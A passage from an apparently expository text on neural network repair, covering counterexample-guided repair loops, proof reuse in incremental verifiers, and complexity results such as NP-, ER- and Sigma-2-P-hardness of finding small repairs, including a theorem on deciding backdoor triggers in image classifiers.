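The possibility of endless rounds caused no visible trouble in Boetius and colleagues' experiments. They repaired digit recognisers, ACAS Xu networks and two kinds of smaller network, running the same verifier in both optimal and early-exit modes. On the digit recognisers and ACAS Xu networks, the optimal mode more often needed fewer rounds, but the early-exit mode usually took less time overall. They leave open why the loop stops in practice with early-exit verifiers. One possible reason is that repair steps in practice often overshoot their requirement a little, which has the same effect as the larger margin.

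They also tried a falsifier, a fast search that can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist. On the digit recogniser it was ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and sometimes found worse violations. The loop needs the verifier only when the falsifier finds no more counterexamples. The proof of minimality still holds, because it allows any listed inputs from the region as long as the last check is complete. But the repair step in these experiments trained the network under constraints instead of computing an exact minimum, so the results are not certified as smallest repairs.

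Linear regression models can be repaired without a counterexample loop, because enforcing the specification at the corners of a region enforces it throughout the region. Boetius and colleagues repaired models with a single input that predict where a record sits in a database. Each region is an interval, so it has only two endpoints to constrain, and one quadratic program finds the repaired model with the lowest squared error on the data, not the smallest weight change. With the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models satisfied the specification after this repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods that use a counterexample loop.

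### Reusing work between rounds

Consecutive rounds verify networks that differ only slightly, so a proof for one network may help verify the next. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, present IVAN, a tool that reuses proofs in branch-and-bound verifiers. A branch-and-bound run produces a tree of splits, whose final branches are the subproblems the verifier could settle. IVAN removes splits that helped little and starts on the new network from the remaining branches. It also favours splits that worked well before. In a small example, a fresh run bounds the output for nine subproblems. Starting from the old final branches reduces this to five, and removing one poor split reduces it to three.

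Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on quantised copies of networks, not on repaired networks. On average, it made verification 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu networks. The speedup depends on how much the weights change. For one digit recogniser, verification was 4.43 times faster after rounding the weights to 16 bits and 2.02 times faster after the coarser rounding to 8 bits.

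They also prove a bound for changes to the output layer. The old tree gives the same result for the new network if the Euclidean length of the change is at most

|LB| / (‖C‖ · η).

Here LB is the old lower bound on the quantity that must not be negative, C is the list of coefficients that combine the outputs into that quantity, and η is the largest Euclidean length of the values entering the layer. A change within this limit cannot alter the sign of LB.

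A repair, however, is meant to alter it. After the first round of the running example, the lead falls short of the margin by up to 0.075, so LB is −0.075. With C = (1, −1) and η = 3.5, the limit is about 0.015, but the second round changes the weights by a further 0.106. The old tree may still be a good starting point, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar tool, DeepInc, built on Marabou. For each branch that the old run ruled out, DeepInc checks whether the same contradiction still follows with the new weights. If the old run found a counterexample, DeepInc first searches the branch that contained it. On five ACAS Xu networks with random weight changes of up to 5%, DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and halved the total time. Between 85%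 and 89% of the old contradictions still held.

According to the abstract, the gains were largest for properties that hold before and after the change, but in the detailed results, speed increased by 61% in those cases and by 4,101% where a counterexample existed. In every test, the verdict was the same for the modified network as for the original, so these figures don't show how well DeepInc handles the final round of a repair loop, when the verdict changes from "violated" to "proved". Yang and colleagues also use DeepInc inside a repair method that limits how far each weight may move, to protect other safety properties. The limit keeps the change small but doesn't minimise it.

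Step 2 may also benefit from reuse. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a version of Marabou that stores impossible combinations of neuron states and applies them to narrower queries about the same network, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Combinations that are impossible within one budget are also impossible within any smaller one, so the binary search for the smallest budget could reuse them whenever it tries a smaller budget.

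Reuse can also slow verification. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied incomplete verifiers that answer many questions about one unchanged network. These verifiers store "templates", ranges of neuron values in a middle layer that are known to guarantee the property. If a new question leads to values inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. An earlier strategy with fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times faster when templates matched often, but up to 14% slower when they rarely did. Das and colleagues' tool first samples 200 questions, then uses templates only where they are likely to save time. It was 1.13 times faster than the fixed strategy on average. The study didn't test reuse when the weights also change, as they do in a repair loop.

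### Replacing the region with bounds

A different approach avoids the loop by enclosing all the values that can enter the output layer. In the running example, h₂ lies between 0.5 and 3.5, and the lead is c·h₂ with c = a − b − 2. The condition c·h₂ ≥ 0.1 has to hold for every h₂ in that range. Linear programming duality turns this "for every" into a second "there is": find numbers p and q, both at least 0, such that

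c = p − q and 0.5p − 3.5q ≥ 0.1.

Any such p and q prove the condition, because p·h₂ is at least 0.5p and q·h₂ is at most 3.5q. The unknowns a, b, p and q never multiply one another, so a linear program can minimise the size of the change. The solution has p = 0.2 and q = 0, and its repair has size 1.1, the same size as the repair the loop found.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* uses this form of duality for regions of similar people. Its theorem guarantees that the repaired network treats everyone in each region alike, and that tighter bounds never require a larger final-layer change. The repair may not be the smallest, because the bounds are loose and the method retrains the earlier layers first. Outside the chosen regions, the evidence is experimental. Across the whole input space, unfairness fell by 93.16% on average, compared with 72.67% for the best earlier method.

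Without that retraining, such bounds would complement the loop. They add constraints, so the repair they produce is at least as large as the smallest repair for the region. The loop omits constraints, so each round gives a size no larger than that minimum. Running both on the same layer with the same measure of size would show how far the repair from the bounds could be from the smallest, even if the loop never stopped.

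*WARP*, another recent method, guarantees its result for each listed sample but not for a region. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which repairs controllers whose safety depends on a whole sequence of actions. ReachECO is guaranteed to stop, and the repaired controller provably meets its safety conditions. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds small logic circuits that override the controller in parts of the input space, so there is no weight change to minimize. An unsafe controller may need many of these circuits.

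## How hard the smallest repair is at listed inputs

Of the exact methods for listed inputs, only the linear program for the output layer is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. The others can take exponential time. Complexity theory helps to tell whether a faster method is possible or the problem itself is hard. The answer depends on which layers may change, how we measure the change, and which values the weights may take.

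### P, NP and ER

Complexity classes contain yes-or-no questions, so we ask whether a given network can be repaired, within a given budget, to meet the conditions set for each input on a given list.

P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the question's length. Linear programming is in P. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)", in which each bracket, called a clause, joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true, and such a choice is a certificate. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm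 solves 3-SAT, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every question of A into a question of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. To prove that repair is NP-hard by reduction, one translates a known NP-hard problem into repair. Translating repair into another problem shows only that repair is no harder than that problem.

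ER, short for the existential theory of the reals, is the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The system x·y = 1, x + x = y has a solution with x = 1/√2, which no fraction equals. A solution may therefore be impossible to write out in digits, so it can't always serve as a certificate. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete*, explain that ER contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers widely believe that all three classes differ. There are excellent general-purpose solvers for problems in NP, but none for ER.

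### The output layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that if only the output layer may change and no activation function follows it, repair is in P when the change is measured by the L1 or L-infinity norm, because a linear program solves it. With the L2 norm, the problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

Finding the smallest repair of the same layer is NP-hard under the L0 size. The proof is a short reduction from set cover, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. We build a network with one output neuron, one value entering it for each set, and all output weights at 0. For each element, we list one input, with a 1 for every set that contains the element and a 0 for the others. The repair must make the output at least 1 at each of these inputs.

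For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the listed inputs are (1, 0, 1) for element 1, (1, 1, 0) for element 2 and (0, 1, 1) for element 3. Any two of the sets cover all three elements, so raising their weights to 1 repairs the network. Conversely, for each element, a repair must change the weight of at least one set containing it, or the output at that element's input stays at 0. The sets whose weights change therefore form a cover, so a repair that changes at most k weights exists exactly when k sets are enough to cover all the elements.

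The argument fails if the repair can also change the bias, because raising the bias to 1 meets every condition with a single change. Adding the all-zero input to the list, with a required output of at most 0, prevents this.

Minimising the L1 size instead would not find the smallest cover. In this network, it raises all three weights to 0.5, which corresponds to using half of each set.

The number of changed weights equals the number of sets in the cover, so the known limits on approximating set cover also apply to L0 repair. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln m of the smallest for any fixed ε > 0, where m is the number of elements, which here is the number of listed inputs.

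### One hidden layer

Sotoudeh and Thakur state that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard, and they cite Goldberger and colleagues for it. But Goldberger and colleagues translate repair into verification, which shows that repairing one layer is no harder than verification. A hardness proof would need a translation in the opposite direction.

That upper bound is NP. In Sälzer and Lange's proof for verification, the certificate records which ReLU neurons are on, and a linear program then checks whether a solution with those neuron states exists. They don't use the solution itself as the certificate, because an earlier proof did so without showing that the solution has few enough digits to be checked in polynomial time. For repair, the certificate records whether each neuron from the repaired layer onwards is on at each listed input.

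The missing direction follows in a few steps from a lemma of Wurm's, which describes a ReLU network that counts the satisfied clauses of a 3-SAT formula. The network has one input z per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Four neurons per variable compute the values

t = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

f = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z).

If z is 1, then t = 1 and f = 0, and if z is 0, then t = 0 and f = 1. For each clause, the network adds three of these values, using t for a plain variable and f for a negated one. Two more neurons cap the sum s at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The output is the total of these capped sums over all m clauses.

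When every z is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Values in between can't raise the maximum output. Since t is positive only if z is above ½, and f only if z is below ½, any clause that adds to the output is also satisfied after we round each z to 0 or 1. If no assignment satisfies the whole formula, the output is therefore at most m − 1 for all real values of z.

We now add a layer in front that takes a single input x and computes z = ReLU(w·x) for each variable, with a separate weight w that starts at ½. Only this layer's weights may change. The only listed input is x = 1, where the output must be at least m. At the start, every z is ½ for this input, so every t and f is 0 and the output is 0.

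If some assignment satisfies the formula, we can repair the network by moving each weight up to 1 for "true" or down to 0 for "false", which is a repair of L-infinity size ½. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is at most m − 1 whatever the weights are, so no repair of any size exists. An algorithm that can tell whether this layer has a repair can also solve 3-SAT. Repairing one hidden layer is therefore NP-hard even at a single listed input and, given the upper bound, NP-complete.

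Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a repair within a given factor of the smallest, however large the factor, under any of the four measures. An algorithm that always returned a repair at most a thousand times larger than the smallest, for example, would still have to find a repair whenever one exists, and so would solve 3-SAT. Loosening the specification slightly, by requiring m − ½ instead of m, doesn't make the problem easier either, because every answer stays the same.

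The free weights must be in a separate layer because each z is an input to four neurons. A single weight before those neurons sets the variable for all four. If the weights into the four neurons could change instead, a repair could make t and f both equal to 1, and the variable would count as both true and false.

### Several layers and the link to training

When several layers may change, unknown weights multiply one another, and results about training show how much harder this makes the problem. Training a network to zero error means finding weights that give every data point exactly its target output. This is a repair problem in which the data points are the listed inputs, every weight may change and there is no budget. The requirement that an output equal its target can be written as two linear inequalities. Deciding whether any repair exists is therefore at least as hard as deciding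 whether a network can reach zero error.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that this training problem is ER-complete for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, even with two inputs, two outputs and only 13 different targets. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow had proved ER-completeness in 2021 for linear activations, but their proof relied on leaving out connections, and their instances would be trivial if all connections were present.

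The problem is in ER because we can treat every weight and neuron value as an unknown and write each neuron as a polynomial condition. To prove hardness, Bertschinger and colleagues start from systems of equations that all have the form X + Y = Z or X·Y = 1, which are already ER-complete to solve. They represent each unknown by the slope of one piece of the network's function rather than by a weight, since many different weights give the same function. They place data points so that these slopes are the only freedom left in the function. Where three such pieces overlap, one more data point forces a linear relation between their slopes, which gives addition.

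The equation X·Y = 1 requires the second output. Each hidden neuron bends the function along a line, and both outputs bend along that line unless the neuron's weight to one of them is zero. The network has so few hidden neurons that the two outputs must share most of their bends, and this relates their slopes by X·Y = 1.

With one output, the same training problem is in NP. A lemma in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2023) helps to explain why. If a hidden neuron has a single outgoing weight a, we can multiply its incoming weights and bias by |a| and replace a by 1 or −1. This doesn't change the function the network computes, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) when c is positive. The rescaling removes the products of unknowns, so only signs and on/off states remain to be guessed. If a neuron has two outgoing weights, its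 incoming weights and bias can absorb only one of them.

This trick doesn't work for the smallest repair, because rescaling the weights changes their distance from the original ones. Take the network y = a·ReLU(u·x) with a = u = 1, and require y ≥ 2 at x = 1. The whole-number weights a = 1 and u = 2 meet this requirement, but the smallest repair under L-infinity raises both weights to √2. So the NP result for training with one output doesn't automatically hold for the smallest repair.

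### One listed input and tiny budgets

The training theorem needs many listed inputs and allows unlimited changes, whereas Wurm proves a theorem about networks with one fixed input and very small changes. Wurm's theorem concerns whether memory faults, which change each stored weight by no more than a given limit, can drive the network to an unsafe output. Replacing "unsafe output" with "output that meets the specification" turns the same construction into a repair problem. In this problem, each weight has its own limit and some weights can't change at all, while an L-infinity budget gives every weight the same limit.

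Wurm also starts from the equations X + Y = Z and X·Y = 1, and confines each unknown to a short interval between ½ and 2. The input is always 1, and every neuron has the identity activation, so it simply outputs its weighted sum. The construction has three parts:

- For each unknown X, a free weight leads from the input to a neuron v(X). Since the input is 1, the neuron's value equals the weight.
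- For X + Y = Z, the specification includes the linear condition v(X) + v(Y) = v(Z).
- For X·Y = 1, the network uses a new free weight q in two places: from v(X) to a neuron m, and from the input to a neuron o. Then m = q·v(X) and o = q. The specification requires o = v(Y) and m = 1, so q equals Y, and X times Y is 1.

If the weights for X, Y and q start at 0.7, 1.4 and 1.4 in the earlier system X·Y = 1, X + X = Y, then m is 0.98, so the network breaks the specification. The only repair with positive weights sets X = 1/√2 and Y = q = √2. Its L-infinity size is √2 − 1.4, or about 0.014. No rational weights repair the network, however close they are to these values.

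The problem stays ER-complete when the limits shrink in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. It also stays ER-complete when ReLU replaces the identity, because all the values in the construction are positive. With fixed weights, the standard verification problems for identity networks are solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from multiplying unknown weights along a path, not from neurons switching on and off.

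The proof requires the weight q to appear in two places. Convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers, share weights in this way, but in a fully connected network each weight belongs to one connection. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is still ER-hard without sharing when each weight has its own independent limit. Bertschinger and colleagues' theorem holds without sharing, but it puts no limit on the changes. Neither theorem establishes how hard it is to find a small repair of a fully connected network at a few listed inputs.

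Both proofs also rely on exact equations, whereas repairing a classifier usually requires only that the desired class lead by at least some margin. If a repair exceeds every margin, rounding its weights slightly won't break it. Bertschinger and colleagues say that approximate training might be in NP for this kind of reason, but they know of no proof. They add that approximate solutions to other ER-complete problems have also tended to be hard to find in practice.

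### Weights on a grid

When several layers of a ReLU network may change, restricting the weights to a quantised grid lowers the complexity of repair at listed inputs from ER to NP. The new weights then have a short enough description to serve as a certificate, and a verifier can check it by running the network on the listed inputs.

Restricting weights to a grid can make the output layer harder to repair. Suppose there is one output neuron, the only listed input sends it a 1 on every connection, and each weight can be either 0 or a whole number specific to that weight. Making the output equal a target then means choosing some of these whole numbers so that they add up to the target. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

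*On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) proves similar results for training. When weights must come from a finite set, training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even for a single data point and identity activations. That case is easy with continuous weights. The hardness for a single data point requires very large weights, as in subset sum. But the paper also proves that training a network with a single hidden neuron on many data points is NP-hard even when the weights are small.

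Doron-Arad gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a fixed number of data points. Its running time is polynomial in the largest number the network can compute, but the exponent grows with the number of data points, so Doron-Arad doesn't expect the algorithm to perform well in practice.

Another theorem by Doron-Arad suggests that training deep networks with discrete weights isn't in NP. The theorem assumes an unproved conjecture from algebra. Its networks use neurons that multiply and divide, so the numbers inside them can become too long to write out. ReLU networks can't produce such numbers, so the theorem doesn't contradict the NP bound for repairing them.

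### Small networks and other tractable cases

Training is NP-hard even with two inputs and one output if the size of the hidden layer is not fixed, as Froese and Hertrich (2023) prove in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*. Their proof encodes a logical formula in data points that force the network's function to form long ridges, which can each run in only a few directions. For each variable, one direction stands for "true" and another for "false". Further data points where ridges cross enforce the clauses.

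Training is also hard for networks with only a few hidden neurons. With exact targets and a single ReLU neuron, training is a linear program, because a positive target fixes the neuron's weighted sum and a target of zero requires the sum to be at most zero. With two hidden neurons, it is NP-hard. Froese and Hertrich also show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can train a network with four hidden neurons in f(d)·nᶜ steps, where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of data points, and the exponent c is the same for every d.

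Some cases are tractable when there are few inputs and few neurons. Brand and colleagues give an algorithm for ReLU networks in which every hidden neuron has one outgoing connection. Their rescaling lemma allows each weight after the first layer to be 1 or −1, so the algorithm tries both values. It also tries every way the neurons can divide the data into points where they are on and points where they are off. A first-layer neuron divides the data by a flat boundary, so it has roughly nᵈ possible divisions instead of 2ⁿ. For each combination, a convex quadratic program finds the remaining weights. The running time is polynomial in n for a fixed network, but the exponent is proportional to d·w·2ʷ for w neurons, so it is very large even for ten neurons.

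Brand and colleagues also show how to replace any network of fixed size with a larger one of the same depth that they can train in polynomial time. They make a separate copy of each hidden neuron for each of its outgoing connections. This method doesn't work for repair, which has to keep the original layers and connections.

Training fixed-size ReLU networks in general has been described as a major open problem. In that problem, the goal is to minimise an error summed over all the data. Repair instead sets a separate condition for each listed input, which makes the fixed-size case easier to settle. Each condition is a combination of polynomial inequalities in the weights, and the number of inequalities depends only on the network. A longer list of inputs adds inequalities but no unknowns, because the unknowns are the weights. When the number of unknowns is fixed, an algorithm can decide in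 polynomial time whether such a system has a solution. The exponent grows with the number of weights, so the algorithm is impractical for all but the smallest networks.

With linear activations, training takes polynomial time in more cases, including networks of fixed size and fully connected networks of any size. Brand and colleagues extend this to some networks with missing connections, including all those with a single output.

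### What the refuted hypothesis changed

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, but it doesn't determine how much time a problem needs. More precise bounds often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, which states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with algorithms that take 2 to the power of a constant times n·log log n/√(log n) steps. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

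The proofs of at least two lower bounds on training time assume something false, though the bounds may still be true. The first is Doron-Arad's theorem on discrete training. For a network of width k and a problem of length N, it ruled out running times of the form f(k)·N^p, where p grows more slowly than k/log k. The second is Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier's result that training a single ReLU neuron takes time n to a power proportional to d. Brand and colleagues had relied on this second bound to call their own algorithm essentially optimal for one neuron.

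Slightly weaker bounds can often replace the lost ones. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't refute. An equivalent form of the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The paper proves that, under this hypothesis, a reduction from 3-SAT gives a similar lower bound for the target problem, with an exponent that depends on how much the reduction enlarges the instance. The clause-counting reduction produces a network whose size is proportional to the formula's. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can always decide within 2 to the power N^0.99 steps whether one layer of an N-neuron network has a repair.

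Froese and Hertrich's result for four hidden neurons rests on a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which implies that no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in a network of n points in f(k)·nᶜ steps with c independent of k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the new algorithms don't refute this assumption and recovers many other bounds from it. Under it, the exponent of n in the training time still can't be independent of d, but the assumption alone doesn't show that the exponent must grow in proportion to d.

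The refutation also gives subexponential algorithms for some related problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists k-set cover, in which each set has at most k elements, among these problems. This doesn't speed up L0 repair, because the reduction above turns set cover into repair, not repair into set cover.

The new 3-SAT algorithms do not affect the NP-hardness results. Those results depend on P ≠ NP, which is still open, and the algorithms take more than polynomial time. The algorithms also make no practical difference to repair tools. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

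### Trained networks

A hardness proof shows that no algorithm is fast on every network by constructing difficult ones. The clause-counting network encodes a logical puzzle in its weights, and training on photographs or flight data is unlikely to produce anything like it. An algorithm could therefore be slow on such networks and still be fast on every network that someone wants to repair.

Bertschinger and colleagues give the example of the art gallery problem, which is to find the fewest guards who can together watch every point of a building. The problem is ER-complete, yet specialised heuristics solve it well in practice. Gradient descent also trains networks with millions of neurons, although it is generally not guaranteed to find the best weights.

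The hard training instances have few spare neurons. A network with one hidden layer and more hidden neurons than data points can fit the data exactly, as long as no input appears with two different targets. So if all its weights may change, such a network has some repair for any consistent list with fewer entries than it has hidden neurons. This result doesn't determine the size of the smallest repair, and it can fail for discrete weights, because the allowed values may not include suitable ones.

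There is also evidence that hardness doesn't depend on precisely chosen weights. Wurm describes a 2026 result by Soltanalian about ReLU networks with small random noise added to every weight and bias. No complete verifier for these networks has a polynomial expected running time, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. But the noise is added to networks that were built to be hard to verify, and the theorem concerns verification rather than repair.

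For trained networks, evidence of how hard the repair is has to come from experiments. Majd and colleagues stopped their solver after ten hours on a network with 256 neurons per hidden layer. The long run may reflect the difficulty of the problem, or only the limits of their solver and the way they wrote the program.

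## How hard repair is over whole regions

Repairing a network over a whole region requires one hard search inside another. The outer search is for new weights, and for each candidate, a verifier must search the region for counterexamples. Problems of this kind seem to lie outside NP, in a class one level above it.

### The polynomial hierarchy

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate, whereas NP requires one for every "yes". By Sälzer and Lange's theorem, deciding whether the region contains a counterexample is NP-complete, so deciding whether the specification holds everywhere in the region is co-NP-complete. NP questions have the form "there is a u such that a condition holds", and co-NP questions have the form "for every v, a condition holds", where u and v are strings of polynomial length and the condition can be checked in polynomial time.

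Sigma-2-P contains the questions of the form "there is a u such that, for every v, a condition holds". Its standard complete problem is to decide, for a formula with two groups of true-or-false variables, u and v, whether some choice of u makes the formula true for every choice of v. For "(u and v) or (not u and not v)" the answer is no, because setting v to the opposite of u always makes the formula false. Pi-2-P contains the questions in the reverse order, "for every v there is a u". In that order the answer for the same formula is yes, because setting u equal to v makes it true.

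Further alternations give higher levels, and all the levels together form the polynomial hierarchy. Sigma-2-P contains both NP and co-NP. Most researchers believe that every level is larger than the one below it. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all higher levels would equal them too, which is called a collapse of the hierarchy.

A second hierarchy uses real numbers in place of strings, and polynomial equations and inequalities as the condition. Its first level is ER. Its second level includes exists-forall-R, the class of questions "are there real numbers u such that, for all real numbers v, the condition holds?" *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2022) shows that these levels stay the same if the conditions use only strict inequalities or if the variables have bounds. It also cites Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem that the levels are exactly those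 of the polynomial hierarchy if the formulas may add real numbers but not multiply them.

Every fixed level of the real hierarchy lies in PSPACE. In October 2026, *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) lowered this upper bound to the counting hierarchy, a family of classes within PSPACE based on counting solutions. The exact relation between the real and polynomial hierarchies is still unknown, according to *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026).

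### Wurm's repair problem

Wurm defined repair over a region as a decision problem in September 2026. An instance consists of a network, a region and a specification described by linear inequalities, a number k, and a set of allowed values for the weights. The question is whether changing at most k weights to allowed values can make the specification hold at every point of the region.

The number k limits how many weights can change, so it is an L0 budget. The problem also covers L-infinity budgets, because k can be set to the total number of weights and the allowed values can limit how far each weight moves. Repair of a single layer is covered too, since every weight outside that layer can be restricted to its old value.

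If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem is in Sigma-2-P. The "there is" part specifies which weights to change and their new values, which takes few digits. The weights are then fixed, so the "for every" part is ordinary verification. Sigma-2-P allows "for every" only over short strings, but a region contains infinitely many inputs, so the proof uses "for every" over activation patterns instead. For every pattern and every inequality in the specification, a linear program must confirm that no input in the region has that pattern and violates that inequality.

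If the weights vary continuously, a repair may need irrational values, which no short string can record. Wurm therefore writes the problem as a statement about real numbers: there are weights θ such that, for every input x and all neuron values h, if x lies in the region and the network computes h from x, then the outputs meet the specification. The neuron values don't need a third block of quantifiers, because θ and x determine them. Each neuron multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, so the condition is polynomial and the problem lies in exists-forall-R.

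Wurm conjectures that each version is complete for its class and lists both as open problems. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation.

### Two lower bounds

When k is 0, no change is allowed, so region repair becomes verification, or checking whether the original network already meets the specification. Verification is co-NP-hard, so region repair is too, even for very narrow networks. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) that verification is co-NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per hidden layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time.

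A region can be a single point, in which case the problem is repair at one listed input. The clause-counting network from the previous section shows that this is NP-hard, even when the weights are restricted to a grid, because its repairs need only the weights 0 and 1. Region repair is therefore both NP-hard and co-NP-hard, so it belongs to neither class unless NP = co-NP. If the weights are continuous and several connections may share a weight, region repair is ER-hard even for a single point, by Wurm's theorem on memory faults.

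### The backdoor theorem

A theorem by Wurm about backdoors gives a stronger bound. A backdoored network behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input, such as the white square that made the earlier digit recogniser answer "7". Given a network, the position of a patch, a finite list of allowed pixel values, a region of inputs and a target label, the trigger problem is to decide whether some choice of these values for the patch makes the network assign the target label to every input in the region.

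Wurm proves that this problem is Sigma-2-P-complete. The hardness proof starts from the question "is there a u such that ψ(u, v) is true for every v?" Here ψ is an "or" of brackets, each of which is an "and" of three literals. The negation of ψ is a 3-SAT formula φ with m clauses, so the question is whether there is a u for which no v satisfies φ.

The clause-counting network for φ takes u and v as inputs, and the patch sets each input in u to 0 or 1. The first output is the number of satisfied clauses, the second is the constant m − ½, and the target is label 2. If no v satisfies φ for the chosen u, the count is at most m − 1 for every v, including values between 0 and 1, so the network always outputs label 2. Otherwise, some v satisfies all m clauses, and the network outputs label 1 for that v.

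### From pixels to weights

Wurm doesn't apply this theorem to repair, but the construction carries over if weights take the place of the pixels. The argument below is a deduction from Wurm's proof, not a published theorem. The repair problem looks like this:

- The network has one constant input c and one input for each variable in v. The region is c = 1 with every v between 0 and 1.
- For each variable in u, a first-layer neuron computes ReLU(w·c) with its own weight w, which may be 0 or 1. Other first-layer neurons pass each v on unchanged.
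- The clause-counting network for φ reads these values. All its weights are fixed.
- The specification is that the count is at most m − ½. The budget k equals the number of variables in u, so it never gets in the way.

Suppose some u makes ψ true for every v. With the weights set to u, the count is at most m − 1 throughout the region, as in the backdoor proof, so the network meets the specification.

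Conversely, suppose some weights repair the network, and read them as u. If some v satisfied φ, the region would contain that v and the count at that v would be m, which would violate the specification. So no v satisfies φ, and ψ(u, v) is true for every v.

Suppose φ is (u or v or v) and (u or not v or not v), with the weight for u starting at 1. Both clauses hold for every v, so the count is 2 throughout the region and exceeds the limit of 1.5. Changing the weight to 0 repairs the network. The first clause then holds only when v is true and the second only when v is false, so the count never exceeds 1.

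The translation takes polynomial time, so region repair with weights on a grid is Sigma-2-P-hard. Given Wurm's upper bound, it is also Sigma-2-P-complete, which would confirm the first of the two conjectures. The argument relies on holding the other weights fixed, as Wurm's problem allows. It doesn't cover repairs that may change every weight in the layer, because such a repair could cut v off from the rest of the network by zeroing the weights that pass it on.

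### Why continuous weights need another step

If each w may take any value between 0 and 1, the construction can give wrong answers, because a weight of ½ makes both a variable and its negation count as false, as Wurm points out for triggers. For example, the single clause (u or not u or u) is true for either value of u, so neither w = 0 nor w = 1 repairs the network. But the count is 1 − 2w for w up to ½, and then 4w − 2 until the count reaches 1, so every w from 0.25 to 0.625 keeps the count within the limit of ½ and repairs the network.

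A penalty on intermediate values removes these false repairs. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, uses the expression z − ReLU(2z − 1), which for z between 0 and 1 equals the distance from z to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the sum of these distances over all the free weights becomes a second output that must be at most 0, every repair must use weights of exactly 0 or 1. The proof for the grid then applies again, so continuous region repair is Sigma-2-P-hard too. This is also a deduction, which neither Wurm nor Lee states.

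The condition P ≤ 0 leaves no room for rounding errors, but the argument works without it. One can keep a single output and require

count + 6m·P ≤ m − ½.

Each of the m clauses has three places, and the value in each place changes by at most twice as much as the weight. Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 therefore raises the count by at most 6m·P, so if any weights meet this condition, the rounded ones do too. A repair with weights of 0 and 1 meets the condition with a margin of ½. The same penalty appears to make the trigger problem with continuous pixel values Sigma-2-P-hard, a question Wurm leaves open.

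It is less clear that continuous repair is complete for exists-forall-R, at least for ReLU networks and bounded regions. Once the weights are fixed, only the corners of the network's linear pieces need checking, as with output-layer repair. Each corner can be specified by listing which neurons are on and which inequalities are tight there. The "for every" part therefore needs only yes-or-no choices, and only the "there is" part needs real numbers. If the problem were complete for exists-forall-R, yes-or-no choices could replace the second block of real numbers in every problem of that class, and no such result seems to be known.

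Blanc and Hansen (2022) found a similar gap in game theory, in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*. Deciding whether a multi-player game has an evolutionarily stable strategy is in exists-forall-R, but they prove it hard only for a smaller class, whose "there is" part uses yes-or-no choices. Completeness results are rare for classes above ER, and *Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) counts only a handful.

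### What this means for repair tools

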